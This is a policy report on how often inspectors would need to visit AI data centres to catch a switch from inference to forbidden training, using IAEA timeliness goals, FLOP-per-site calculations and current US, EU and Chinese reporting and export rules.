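# Inspection schedules for AI data centres that can switch between training and other uses

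## What inspectors would check and why a change of use matters

An inspection schedule sets when outside inspectors may check a facility and what triggers a visit. AI data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips for building and running AI models, are unusually hard to schedule inspections for because their use can change quickly without visible signs. Suppose an operator has declared to a foreign inspectorate that its chips only run a finished model for customers. Inspectors arrive on Monday, count the chips, look through the day's records and find everything as declared. On Tuesday the operator's engineers assign half of those chips to training a new model, which the agreement forbids. No truck has come or gone, and the building looks as it did on Monday. If the next visit is six months away, the inspectors will have checked only one day in roughly 180.

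No known international agreement sends inspectors into AI data centres today. The United States has a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and on 3 December 2026 the White House announced its first milestones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls and a board committee's review by the end of January. None involves visiting a data centre. The technology for checking what chips do is also unfinished. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described a small group of engineers still working on it in August. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data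 centres down, because nobody could yet show that a running one was only doing inference. A workable check on changes of use would therefore help operators too, since without one they may be unable to operate at all under such a treaty.

### Training, inference and the machines that do both

Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Training happens in stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tuned it on selected examples, and finally applied reinforcement learning, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

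Reinforcement learning makes it hard for an outside observer to distinguish training from inference. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, so a chip in the middle of a training run can spend hours on the same work as a chip that serves customers. Only the later weight adjustment makes the run training. One site could write the answers while a second site, possibly in another country, updates the weights. Under a rule that counts only weight changes, the first site would be classed as an inference facility even though it supplies a training run. The people drafting the rule have to decide whether that is acceptable.

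A training run is usually measured by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of that year's most powerful models at about 10^25 FLOP. A small group of chips running for a long time can reach the same total as a large group running briefly. The time a given number of chips needs to reach that total determines how far apart visits can be.

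Capacity needs a common unit as well, because sites mix chips of different generations. Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. A plain count is not enough for a data centre such as Colossus 1 in Memphis, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, including H100s, H200s and GB200s (Çakmak, 2026, *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center*).

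An inspector at such a site would see chips, racks, cables, switches, storage and power equipment, but could rarely tell from any one of these whether the site was being used for training or inference.

Inspectors can count the chips to gauge a site's capacity and examine them for tampering. Very fast links join the chips in a rack into what is nearly one machine. NVIDIA describes a rack in which 72 chips exchange data at up to 1,800 gigabytes per second, and it promotes those links for inference, since large models split across many chips need them to answer users quickly. The slower network between racks is a better sign of whether a site is suited to training. A large training run needs a lot of bandwidth between racks to keep thousands of chips synchronised, so some proposals would cap that bandwidth.

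Storage holds training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model, but having a storage system with those functions does not prove that a site is training. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a catalogue of software the company has released, includes one file system that loads training data, saves checkpoints and also looks up cached data for inference. Power is a rough guide to the amount of computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could estimate a site's FLOP from its total energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. A busy inference site also draws a lot of power, so the total alone would not have revealed the Tuesday switch.

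The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Switching as ordinary business

The Monday-and-Tuesday case matters more because switching is common, quick and not suspicious in itself. The *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the most powerful AI, notes that most chips that run AI can also train it. Operators have a commercial reason to use them for both, since customer demand falls at night and leaves chips free for training.

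DeepSeek posted an overview of its inference system on the Chinese site Zhihu on 1 March 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the passage on how DeepSeek reassigns its servers. During the day, when demand is high, every node (a server with eight chips) serves users. At night, DeepSeek moves some nodes to research and training. All of the serving ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and most of the arithmetic used the same 8-bit number format as training.

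Over the day that DeepSeek reported, an average of about 227 nodes, or some 1,800 chips, were serving users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that 2,048 H800s trained the V3 model, so DeepSeek was serving users with nearly as many chips as it had used for training. The account is DeepSeek's own, but it is about engineering and cost, and the company had little reason to invent a nightly change of use.

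*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from ByteDance and two Hong Kong universities, describes an earlier system that makes such a switch. It started from two separate groups of chips, one for training and one for inference. Use of the inference group was lowest before dawn, came close to 95% at the evening peak, and averaged about 65% over a week. Meanwhile, training jobs in the other group waited more than 50 minutes on average for free machines.

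Aryl lends the idle inference servers to the waiting jobs. The software that manages inference predicts how many servers it can spare and reports the number to a coordinating program. Each side keeps a list of the servers under its control, and the coordinator adds the spare ones to the training side's list, after which training jobs start on them. When customers return, the coordinator selects the servers it can take back with the least disruption, stops the jobs there and removes those servers from the list. The change of use is an edit to a list and requires no recabling, which is the important detail for an inspector.

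Li and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation, using 15 days of records from 3,544 training chips and 4,160 inference chips, covering 50,390 training jobs. The average wait fell from 3,072 to 2,008 seconds, and the average time to finish a job fell from about 4.6 hours to 3.1. The share of all chips in use rose from 52% to 66%, and lending alone was enough for that rise, without the paper's other improvements. In a physical test on 64 chips, taking servers back interrupted about 9% of the jobs, and the average time lost was 63 seconds.

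That last figure measures the disruption to ordinary jobs on chips that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an operator could start a frontier run across tens of thousands of chips. Aryl also had an obstacle that DeepSeek did not, because its inference chips were weaker than its training chips and at most 21% of the training jobs could run on any type. A facility that uses one type of chip for both purposes avoids this obstacle. Someone would still have to measure the switching time, meaning how long a facility needs to go from a permitted use to training, at each site. But for routine work it is clearly closer to minutes than to the months between inspections.

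Whole sites also change use, but slowly and publicly, so inspectors would be unlikely to miss these changes and would have more trouble with nightly ones. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, with over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, mainly to serve its customers. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that the site had been meant primarily for Grok, the model of Elon Musk's own AI company, and that a second site, Colossus 2, was by then training the next Grok. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it poor at training, and that this was a key reason for the lease. If so, some sites are harder to convert between uses than one would expect from their chip counts, and inspectors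 would have grounds to treat them differently.

### What the rule forbids

Inspectors can only check compliance with a particular rule, and different rules require different proof. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training. A visit can establish the first, because the violation is physical (too many chips, or networks that are too fast) and the operator would need lorries and electricians to undo it. For the second, they think visits would probably have to be combined with chips that log their own activity.

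Unauthorised training can mean several things, such as a run that exceeds an agreed limit on total FLOP. Under such a limit, a site may legally train small models, so the inspector has to add up the FLOP used in each run. The total has to cover every session of the run, since an operator can save a checkpoint at dawn and resume from it the next night. It may also have to cover several sites. MIRI warns that closely monitoring very large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread a run over many smaller ones. Observing a site for one day can't produce this total, so the inspector needs a record of the whole interval and some way to tell which sessions belong to the same model.

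To enforce a ban on undeclared or unlicensed runs, inspectors would instead look for computing that is not on a list of permitted runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outlines a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that owns the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. At first, only large runs would require notification. The obvious way to cheat is to declare one model and train another under its name, so inspectors would have to identify the model, data and code as well as the amount of computing.

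A third possibility is to forbid all training at a given site, as in the opening case. This is the simplest rule to state, and a single proven weight change of any size is a violation. An operator who would like to lend out idle machines at night loses the most under this rule. The fourteen percentage points of extra use in the ByteDance simulation give some idea of the loss, though only for one company's workload on old hardware. The inspector also has to establish that no training took place on any chip, on any night. An exception for small tuning jobs would help the operator, but inspectors would again have to add up the training done.

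### Five meanings of "schedule"

People who propose regular inspections can have quite different arrangements in mind:

- Visits on fixed dates, which both sides know in advance. An operator who can clear the chips in minutes can train until the evening before. Such a visit may still catch whatever is slow to undo, such as missing chips, new cabling or a gap in a log.
- An annual quota. The agreement grants a number of visits per year and the inspectorate picks the days. The operator cannot foresee the day but can count, and once the last visit is over the rest of the year is free.
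- Random dates, drawn so that any day may bring a visit, including the day after the last one. The same principle works on data: in the LessWrong discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, one participant describes checks in which the operator cannot predict which network link the inspectors will sample, or when.
- Checks that an event sets off, for instance a declared change of use, the notice before a large run or a strange reading on a power meter.
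- Continuous monitoring by cameras, meters or activity logs. People then visit mainly to read and maintain the instruments.

Inspecting a facility after each change of use puts the effort where the change is, but this approach has two weaknesses. First, a dishonest operator won't announce the change, so inspectors need another way to detect it. Second, at a site that works as DeepSeek's did, machines change use every evening and again every morning, or about 730 times a year. An inspectorate will not send a team each time, so it would have to approve the pattern in advance, within limits, and use instruments to monitor individual switches.

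The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors could verify today or soon how computing is divided between training and inference. In the same brief, however, it says that add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot show what a chip is computing. It also reports that expert estimates of what it would take to build verification hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. MIRI is hopeful that inspectors could learn the normal patterns of power and network traffic from sample workloads, but it concedes that such indirect methods are hard to secure against an operator who tries to defeat them. The board's claim that inspectors could verify the split today or soon therefore seems safest for operators who have some reason to cooperate.

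Suppose two inspectorates monitor the data centre from the opening case. One sends someone every day to walk the aisles and count chips. The other comes twice a year and collects a log of what every chip did since the last visit. The daily inspector could stand beside the machines on Tuesday and not notice the switch. The twice-yearly team would find it and could date it to the hour, provided that the operator could not falsify the log, but might find it five months late, long after the forbidden model was finished. The frequency of visits limits how late inspectors can discover a switch, but only if their methods can detect it. It is an open question how much frequency and method each matter for a facility that can change its use overnight, and whether one frequency and one procedure could serve every site or each would need its own.

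## How much training fits between two visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has long based the time between inspections on its estimate of how quickly a state could turn the material at a site into bomb components. The equivalent for a data centre is how long its chips would have to train to reach a forbidden total of FLOP. At a large site with a low limit, this takes hours or even minutes, so inspectors could not visit often enough.

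### How the IAEA derives its timing

The IAEA starts with a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

The estimate pessimistically assumes that the state already has every plant and workshop it needs, has rehearsed with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

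From these estimates come the timeliness goals, the target detection times that help determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA listed them in the 2001 edition of the glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
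| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals differ because some materials take longer than others to turn into a weapon. Metal only needs shaping, and a compound needs one more chemical step. Irradiated fuel is so radioactive that the state has to separate the plutonium in a shielded plant first. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which takes even longer.

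Inspectors also have to consider both what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, in which the state removes a significant quantity of the material all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes many small amounts over a long period. The timeliness goals are meant for detecting abrupt diversion. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors compare what came in and went out over a whole accounting period with what remains, usually looking for a small discrepancy that has built up.

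The goals vary by state. The 2001 glossary allows longer ones where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The 2022 edition describes plans for each state as a whole and defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect one step towards a weapon. Very small facilities get at most one routine inspection a year.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the IAEA's safeguards did not meet their own standard. He found the conversion time for metal realistic because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the detection goal for that material is one month, so a state could finish its components about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. He also thought both periods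 were far too short for diplomacy. There would not even be time for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. Actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

According to Cochran, an advisory group proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such. A designer of AI inspections can therefore use the method without treating a month or a year as a tested standard.

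### The same calculation for chips

For AI, the significant quantity becomes a total of FLOP, and the conversion time becomes the time that a site's chips need to perform it:

time available = switching time + total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run actually achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. The cautious value for the switching time is close to zero, because a determined operator would have the code, data and staff ready before the inspectors left. The IAEA assumes rehearsed workshops for the same reason.

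A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid new ones above 10^24. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents could remain outside monitored facilities. An H100 has a rated peak of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues also assume when estimating training costs, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

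The table below extends this to larger sites. All of the times are calculated from the same assumptions (H100s, FP8, 50% utilisation, no switching time), not measured.

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days |
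| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

Real training is slower than the formula predicts. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, or 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 alone took less than that, so the formula gives it at most 23 days, but the actual run took about two and a half times as long. An inspectorate should still plan with the shorter figure, since an operator trying to finish before the next visit may run its chips harder than one with no deadline. A factor of two or three in either direction is a reasonable margin of error for every entry in the table.

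The formula also assumes that training starts from nothing, but the operator of an inference site can often continue training a finished model already held there. The IAEA's conversion times depend on the starting material for the same reason. If the limit covers a model's whole training history, the calculation should use only the FLOP remaining before the model reaches the limit. Suppose that a site with 100,000 H100s serves a model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The site could add the 10^23 FLOP needed to reach a limit of 10^24 in 17 minutes. If the limit instead counts only new training, the operator can add almost 10^24 FLOP to any model it already has without breaking the rule.

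Protracted diversion also has an equivalent in AI training. If the roughly 1,800 chips that served DeepSeek's users trained for eight hours every night, they would pass a total of 10^24 FLOP after about 20 nights, though no single night's work would look large.

### Which sites periodic visits can cover

A visit can stop a run before it reaches the limit only if the time available covers the gap between visits, the time inspectors need to analyse what they found, and the time governments need to react. The last two are easy to forget, and they were the core of Cochran's complaint about the nuclear goals.

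A site with 10,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Monthly visits, two weeks of analysis and a month of negotiation add up to about 74 days, so inspectors could expose the run well before it reached the limit. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach the same limit in 11.7 days. Weekly visits would then leave less than five days for analysis and negotiation, and few governments settle a dispute over a treaty violation that quickly. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the larger site would reach it in 2.8 hours, so even daily visits would usually come too late.

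The formula also gives the largest site for which a given gap between visits is short enough. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a 30-day gap is short enough only for sites with fewer than about 390 H100s, even with no time set aside for analysis or reaction. The maximum falls to about 130 H100s for a 90-day gap and 32 for a one-year gap. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the maximums for the same three gaps are about 39,000, 13,000 and 3,200 H100s. The IAEA's three intervals could therefore be assigned to AI sites by size, though under a low limit they would suit only very small sites.

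Periodic visits can be frequent enough when the training limit is high and the site is small, but no realistic frequency is enough for low limits and large sites, which also need a safeguard that operates between visits. Scher and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. Their draft starts with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips, and relies on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips to reduce the number of inspections later.

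Random timing would change the operator's odds of finishing a training run before the next visit, but not how long the chips need to complete it. The section on fixed, annual and random visits discusses those odds.

### Why a safe interval does not stay safe

An interval that is short enough this year may be too long next year, for several reasons.

If an operator replaces its chips with ones that are twice as fast, a given training run takes half as long, even though the number of chips stays the same. Inspectors would therefore have to recalculate a site's H100-equivalents after every upgrade. Colossus 1 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 5.3 days if each of its 220,000 processors were only as fast as an H100, though its mixture of chip types may lower utilisation. An operator could also roughly halve its training time without buying anything by learning to train in 8-bit instead of 16-bit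 arithmetic, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit.

Clusters are also growing, and a single training run may use chips in more than one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. One such site needs 234 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so quarterly visits might be adequate if it trained alone. Twenty of them have as many chips as the 100,000-chip site in the table, and would need 11.7 days if the links between them caused no delay. Slow links would add an uncertain amount of time, depending on the training method. When the inspectorate sets the interval for a small site, it therefore has to consider both that site's chips and which other sites the operator, or the state behind it, could connect to it. Scher and Thiergart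 conclude that against a well-resourced state it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres.

Algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, so models trained just below the limit become more capable every year. It does not change how quickly a data centre can perform a fixed number of FLOP. But an inspectorate that wants to keep the same level of ability out of reach has to lower the limit and inspect more often, because a data centre can reach a lower limit sooner.

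Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of progress of about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and 100,000 H100s could reach it in about 10 hours instead of 11.7 days. The rate is uncertain. With twofold progress a year, reaching the limit would take about a day and a half, and with fivefold a little over two hours. Weekly visits would be too infrequent after three years at any of these rates.

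Scher and colleagues note that the same progress also shrinks the smallest cluster that needs monitoring by the same factor of three. Their allowance of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second, and they worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become relevant. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Restricting research is a drastic way to keep an inspection schedule valid, and many people who would accept inspections of data centres would probably reject it.

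Progress can also come in sudden jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery would cut an interval of 11.7 days to 1.6, perhaps before the inspectorate had heard of it. An interval fixed in a treaty's main text would be slow to change. The inspection schedule could at least keep up with gradual progress if the treaty instead fixed the formula and let a technical body update the inputs every few months.

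### Computation leaves nothing to weigh

An advantage of the nuclear method is that the material continues to exist. If a state removes 8 kg of plutonium in March, the 8 kg are still missing in June. Inspectors subtract the amount they find from the recorded amount, and the difference is evidence however late they arrive. A state that cheats has to hide the gap, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection and replacing real fuel with dummy fuel.

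A data centre that trained a forbidden model in March still has the same chips in June. Its operator doesn't need to borrow replacements or build dummies to hide a loss, as someone diverting nuclear material might, because training removes nothing from the racks. An inspection that would detect a nuclear diversion three months afterwards may therefore find no sign of the training.

Enrichment plants are a closer comparison, because the worry there is also about how the operator uses the equipment. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, who reviewed the risks of centrifuge plants, as saying that once such a plant has been modified to make weapons-grade instead of low-enriched uranium, it typically reaches full production within hours, whereas an older gaseous diffusion plant takes months. Inspectors once had great difficulty ruling out such a switch between visits. Miller writes that confidence improved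 dramatically after 1995, when they began to collect particles from surfaces near the centrifuges. Some uranium almost always escapes, and its composition shows what the plant has been making. The improvement came from finding evidence that remained after the activity ended, rather than from visiting more often.

Training can leave traces of its own, such as the new model's weights, checkpoints, and records of which jobs ran on which chips. But the operator can erase these files or move them elsewhere, while particles on a wall are hard to remove completely. Records that inspectors can secure and check make the gap between visits less important, and a later section covers how they might do this.

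Scher and Thiergart describe the nearest equivalent to weighing nuclear material. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The difficulty is precision, which is also a problem for nuclear inspectors. Cochran put the measurement error at a plant that separates plutonium at 0.5–1% of what passes through it. He estimated that a state could remove a significant quantity of plutonium from a large commercial plant in about a month without the loss exceeding that error.

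The same applies to chips. Suppose that inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100s can account for 99% of the chip-hours. The missing 1% equals 1,000 H100s running continuously, which would take 11.7 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^26. So at a large site, even a very good account may be too imprecise to enforce a low limit such as 10^24 FLOP.

### What late detection is still worth

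Inspectors will often be late under any affordable schedule, so it matters whether a late discovery still achieves anything. In the nuclear case, the IAEA hopes the risk of early detection will deter states, but a state that already has its bomb may care much less about being found out. A forbidden model is in some ways worse, because the operator can copy it to another country as quickly as any other large file, and confiscating one copy does not remove the others.

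Still, a model does not suddenly become dangerous when its training reaches a FLOP limit. An operator willing to cheat would probably want to go well past the limit, and the time between visits restricts how far it can get. In one day, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24, daily checks that reliably detect training could not prevent a violation, but they would keep it below nine times the limit. With weekly checks the operator could reach about 60 times the limit, and with monthly checks about 260 times. Frequent visits are therefore useful even when they can't detect training before it passes the limit, provided that someone acts quickly on the finding.

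Even a late discovery can also allow other governments to interrupt the operator's next steps. The operator may need further training to make the model useful, and it needs chips to run the model for many users. Other governments can press for the removal of those chips or stop supplying new ones. They can also shorten the interval between inspections at the operator's other sites, just as the IAEA allows longer timeliness goals in states with a clean record. These measures don't help much if a single copy of the model on a few machines can already cause serious harm. If limits are set close to that level of capability, a schedule designed only to find violations afterwards would be a poor substitute for preventing them.

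## What operators must declare, and how often

Inspectors need a written declaration of how many chips an operator has and what they are used for, so they can compare it with what they find. If an operator has declared that a hall holds 10,000 chips, all running inference, then 400 extra chips or a single training job in the logs is a discrepancy the operator has to explain. Without a declaration, either could be ordinary business, and inspectors would learn little from finding it. Nuclear inspectors depend on the same comparison when they look for missing plutonium.

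A declaration can describe a model (how much computation went into it and how the developer tested it), a facility (its location, chips and uses) or the chips (who bought them and where they are now). In the opening case, only the facility's use had changed, while the chips stayed where they were and the new model did not exist yet. To reveal such a change directly, a law would have to require operators to state what they use their chips for and to update the statement whenever that use changes. None of the American, European and Chinese rules below requires this. Most of them cover models or chips, so they would reveal a switch indirectly if at all, and often months late.

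### A quarterly report that never took effect

The United States came closest to collecting reports on both models and facilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to obtain information from companies developing powerful models. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports quarterly.

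A company would have had to report if it carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second would also have triggered reporting. That speed is equal to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. The bureau thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

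Notifications would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training activities, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them and the results of its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from its reply and seven days for any clarification. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Such affirmations are useful to an inspector because a false one is much harder to excuse than silence, which may only mean that the company overlooked a form.

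The bureau could also have checked the answers. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, which lets the president inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. The law would therefore have allowed visits to data centres, though the proposal did not schedule any.

Suppose that on 16 April, one day after a notification, a company switches an inference site with 100,000 H100s to a training run of 10^26 operations. By the calculation in the previous section, the run takes 11.7 days and ends on 27 or 28 April. The company reports it on 15 July, about 11 weeks later, and the bureau gets detailed answers in mid-August at the earliest. An honest company would probably have planned so large a run months ahead and listed it in January or April. The duty to declare plans was therefore more useful than the duty to report past activity. It would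 also have helped a visiting inspector, who could have treated any unlisted run of that size as a violation without waiting for the next report.

The same site could have completed a smaller training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in about six days without having to report it. The cluster report would not have shown the switch either, because the site's location and computing power would not have changed.

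*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never took effect.

### Rules about models

The EU's AI Act sets the tightest deadline among the rules now in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A developer that plans its run properly knows before training starts that it will pass this threshold, but one that waits until it does and then takes the full two weeks could add another 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 12 times the threshold, on 100,000 H100s. The notice concerns the model, wherever the developer trained it, so the Commission cannot learn from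 it that a particular data centre has changed its use. And since the Act applies to models that developers put on the EU market, it may never cover a model that a company trains abroad and keeps to itself.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability, and gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. "Inspect" in that headline means testing a model, not visiting the data centre where it runs.

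The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

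The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to describe their cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. None of the questions described in these accounts was about which data centres were being used for training, or when.

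It is not entirely clear how binding the letters were. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI systems a company need not answer a simple request, but risks a fine for a misleading answer. According to Euractiv, developers have a legal duty to answer, but a company that ignores the first request risks a fine only after a second one.

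The Commission's request procedure is slow compared with a training run. On 11 October, seven weeks after the requests, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete four consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP. The requests may work well for examining a company's safety practices, but they would be a poor way to detect a change of use quickly.

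American state laws also apply to developers and their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule, the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A Californian summary might mention a model that the developer had trained since the previous summary, but because it reports on risks, it could be accurate without naming any data centre.

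Bills in Congress take a similar approach. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would have developers send Commerce periodic confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. On 19 November its sponsor published a revised outline, which *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes as a federal minimum that would generally leave stricter state laws in place.

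Fist and colleagues also discuss the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which a developer would have to report an unreleased model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up AI research. This would cover some of the models that a secret training run might produce, but the developer would have nothing to report until the model existed and had shown this ability.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some providers to register their algorithms with the authorities when they offer a service to the public. The rules don't cover research and development that stays inside a company or institute, so an operator could switch an inference site to training without having to register anything until it released the result.

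### Rules about chips and customers

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department's newest export rule, covers changes of use, but defines them by customer. It took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until January. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting abroad the American chips they cannot buy.

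A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Under the previous section's assumptions, 750 H100s would train a model to 10^24 FLOP in 15.6 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites.

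The rule also covers chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre must obtain authorisation before it starts using them to serve restricted companies above the threshold. For example, a data centre in Portugal that has 5,000 H100s and serves local banks would need a licence to start renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, even if that company only ran inference. This provision would not apply if the data centre instead used all 5,000 to train a model for a Portuguese company.

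The kind of computation does matter in two situations, however. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the licence requirement extends to remote access used to train models for restricted companies, so the operator cannot avoid it by renting to an intermediary. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or posts. A Chinese retailer could rent 1,000 H100s in Portugal for product recommendations without triggering the requirement. If it began training a language model on them, the exemption would presumably end and the operator would need a licence. The operator might not notice the change, because it would still be renting the same chips to the same customer.

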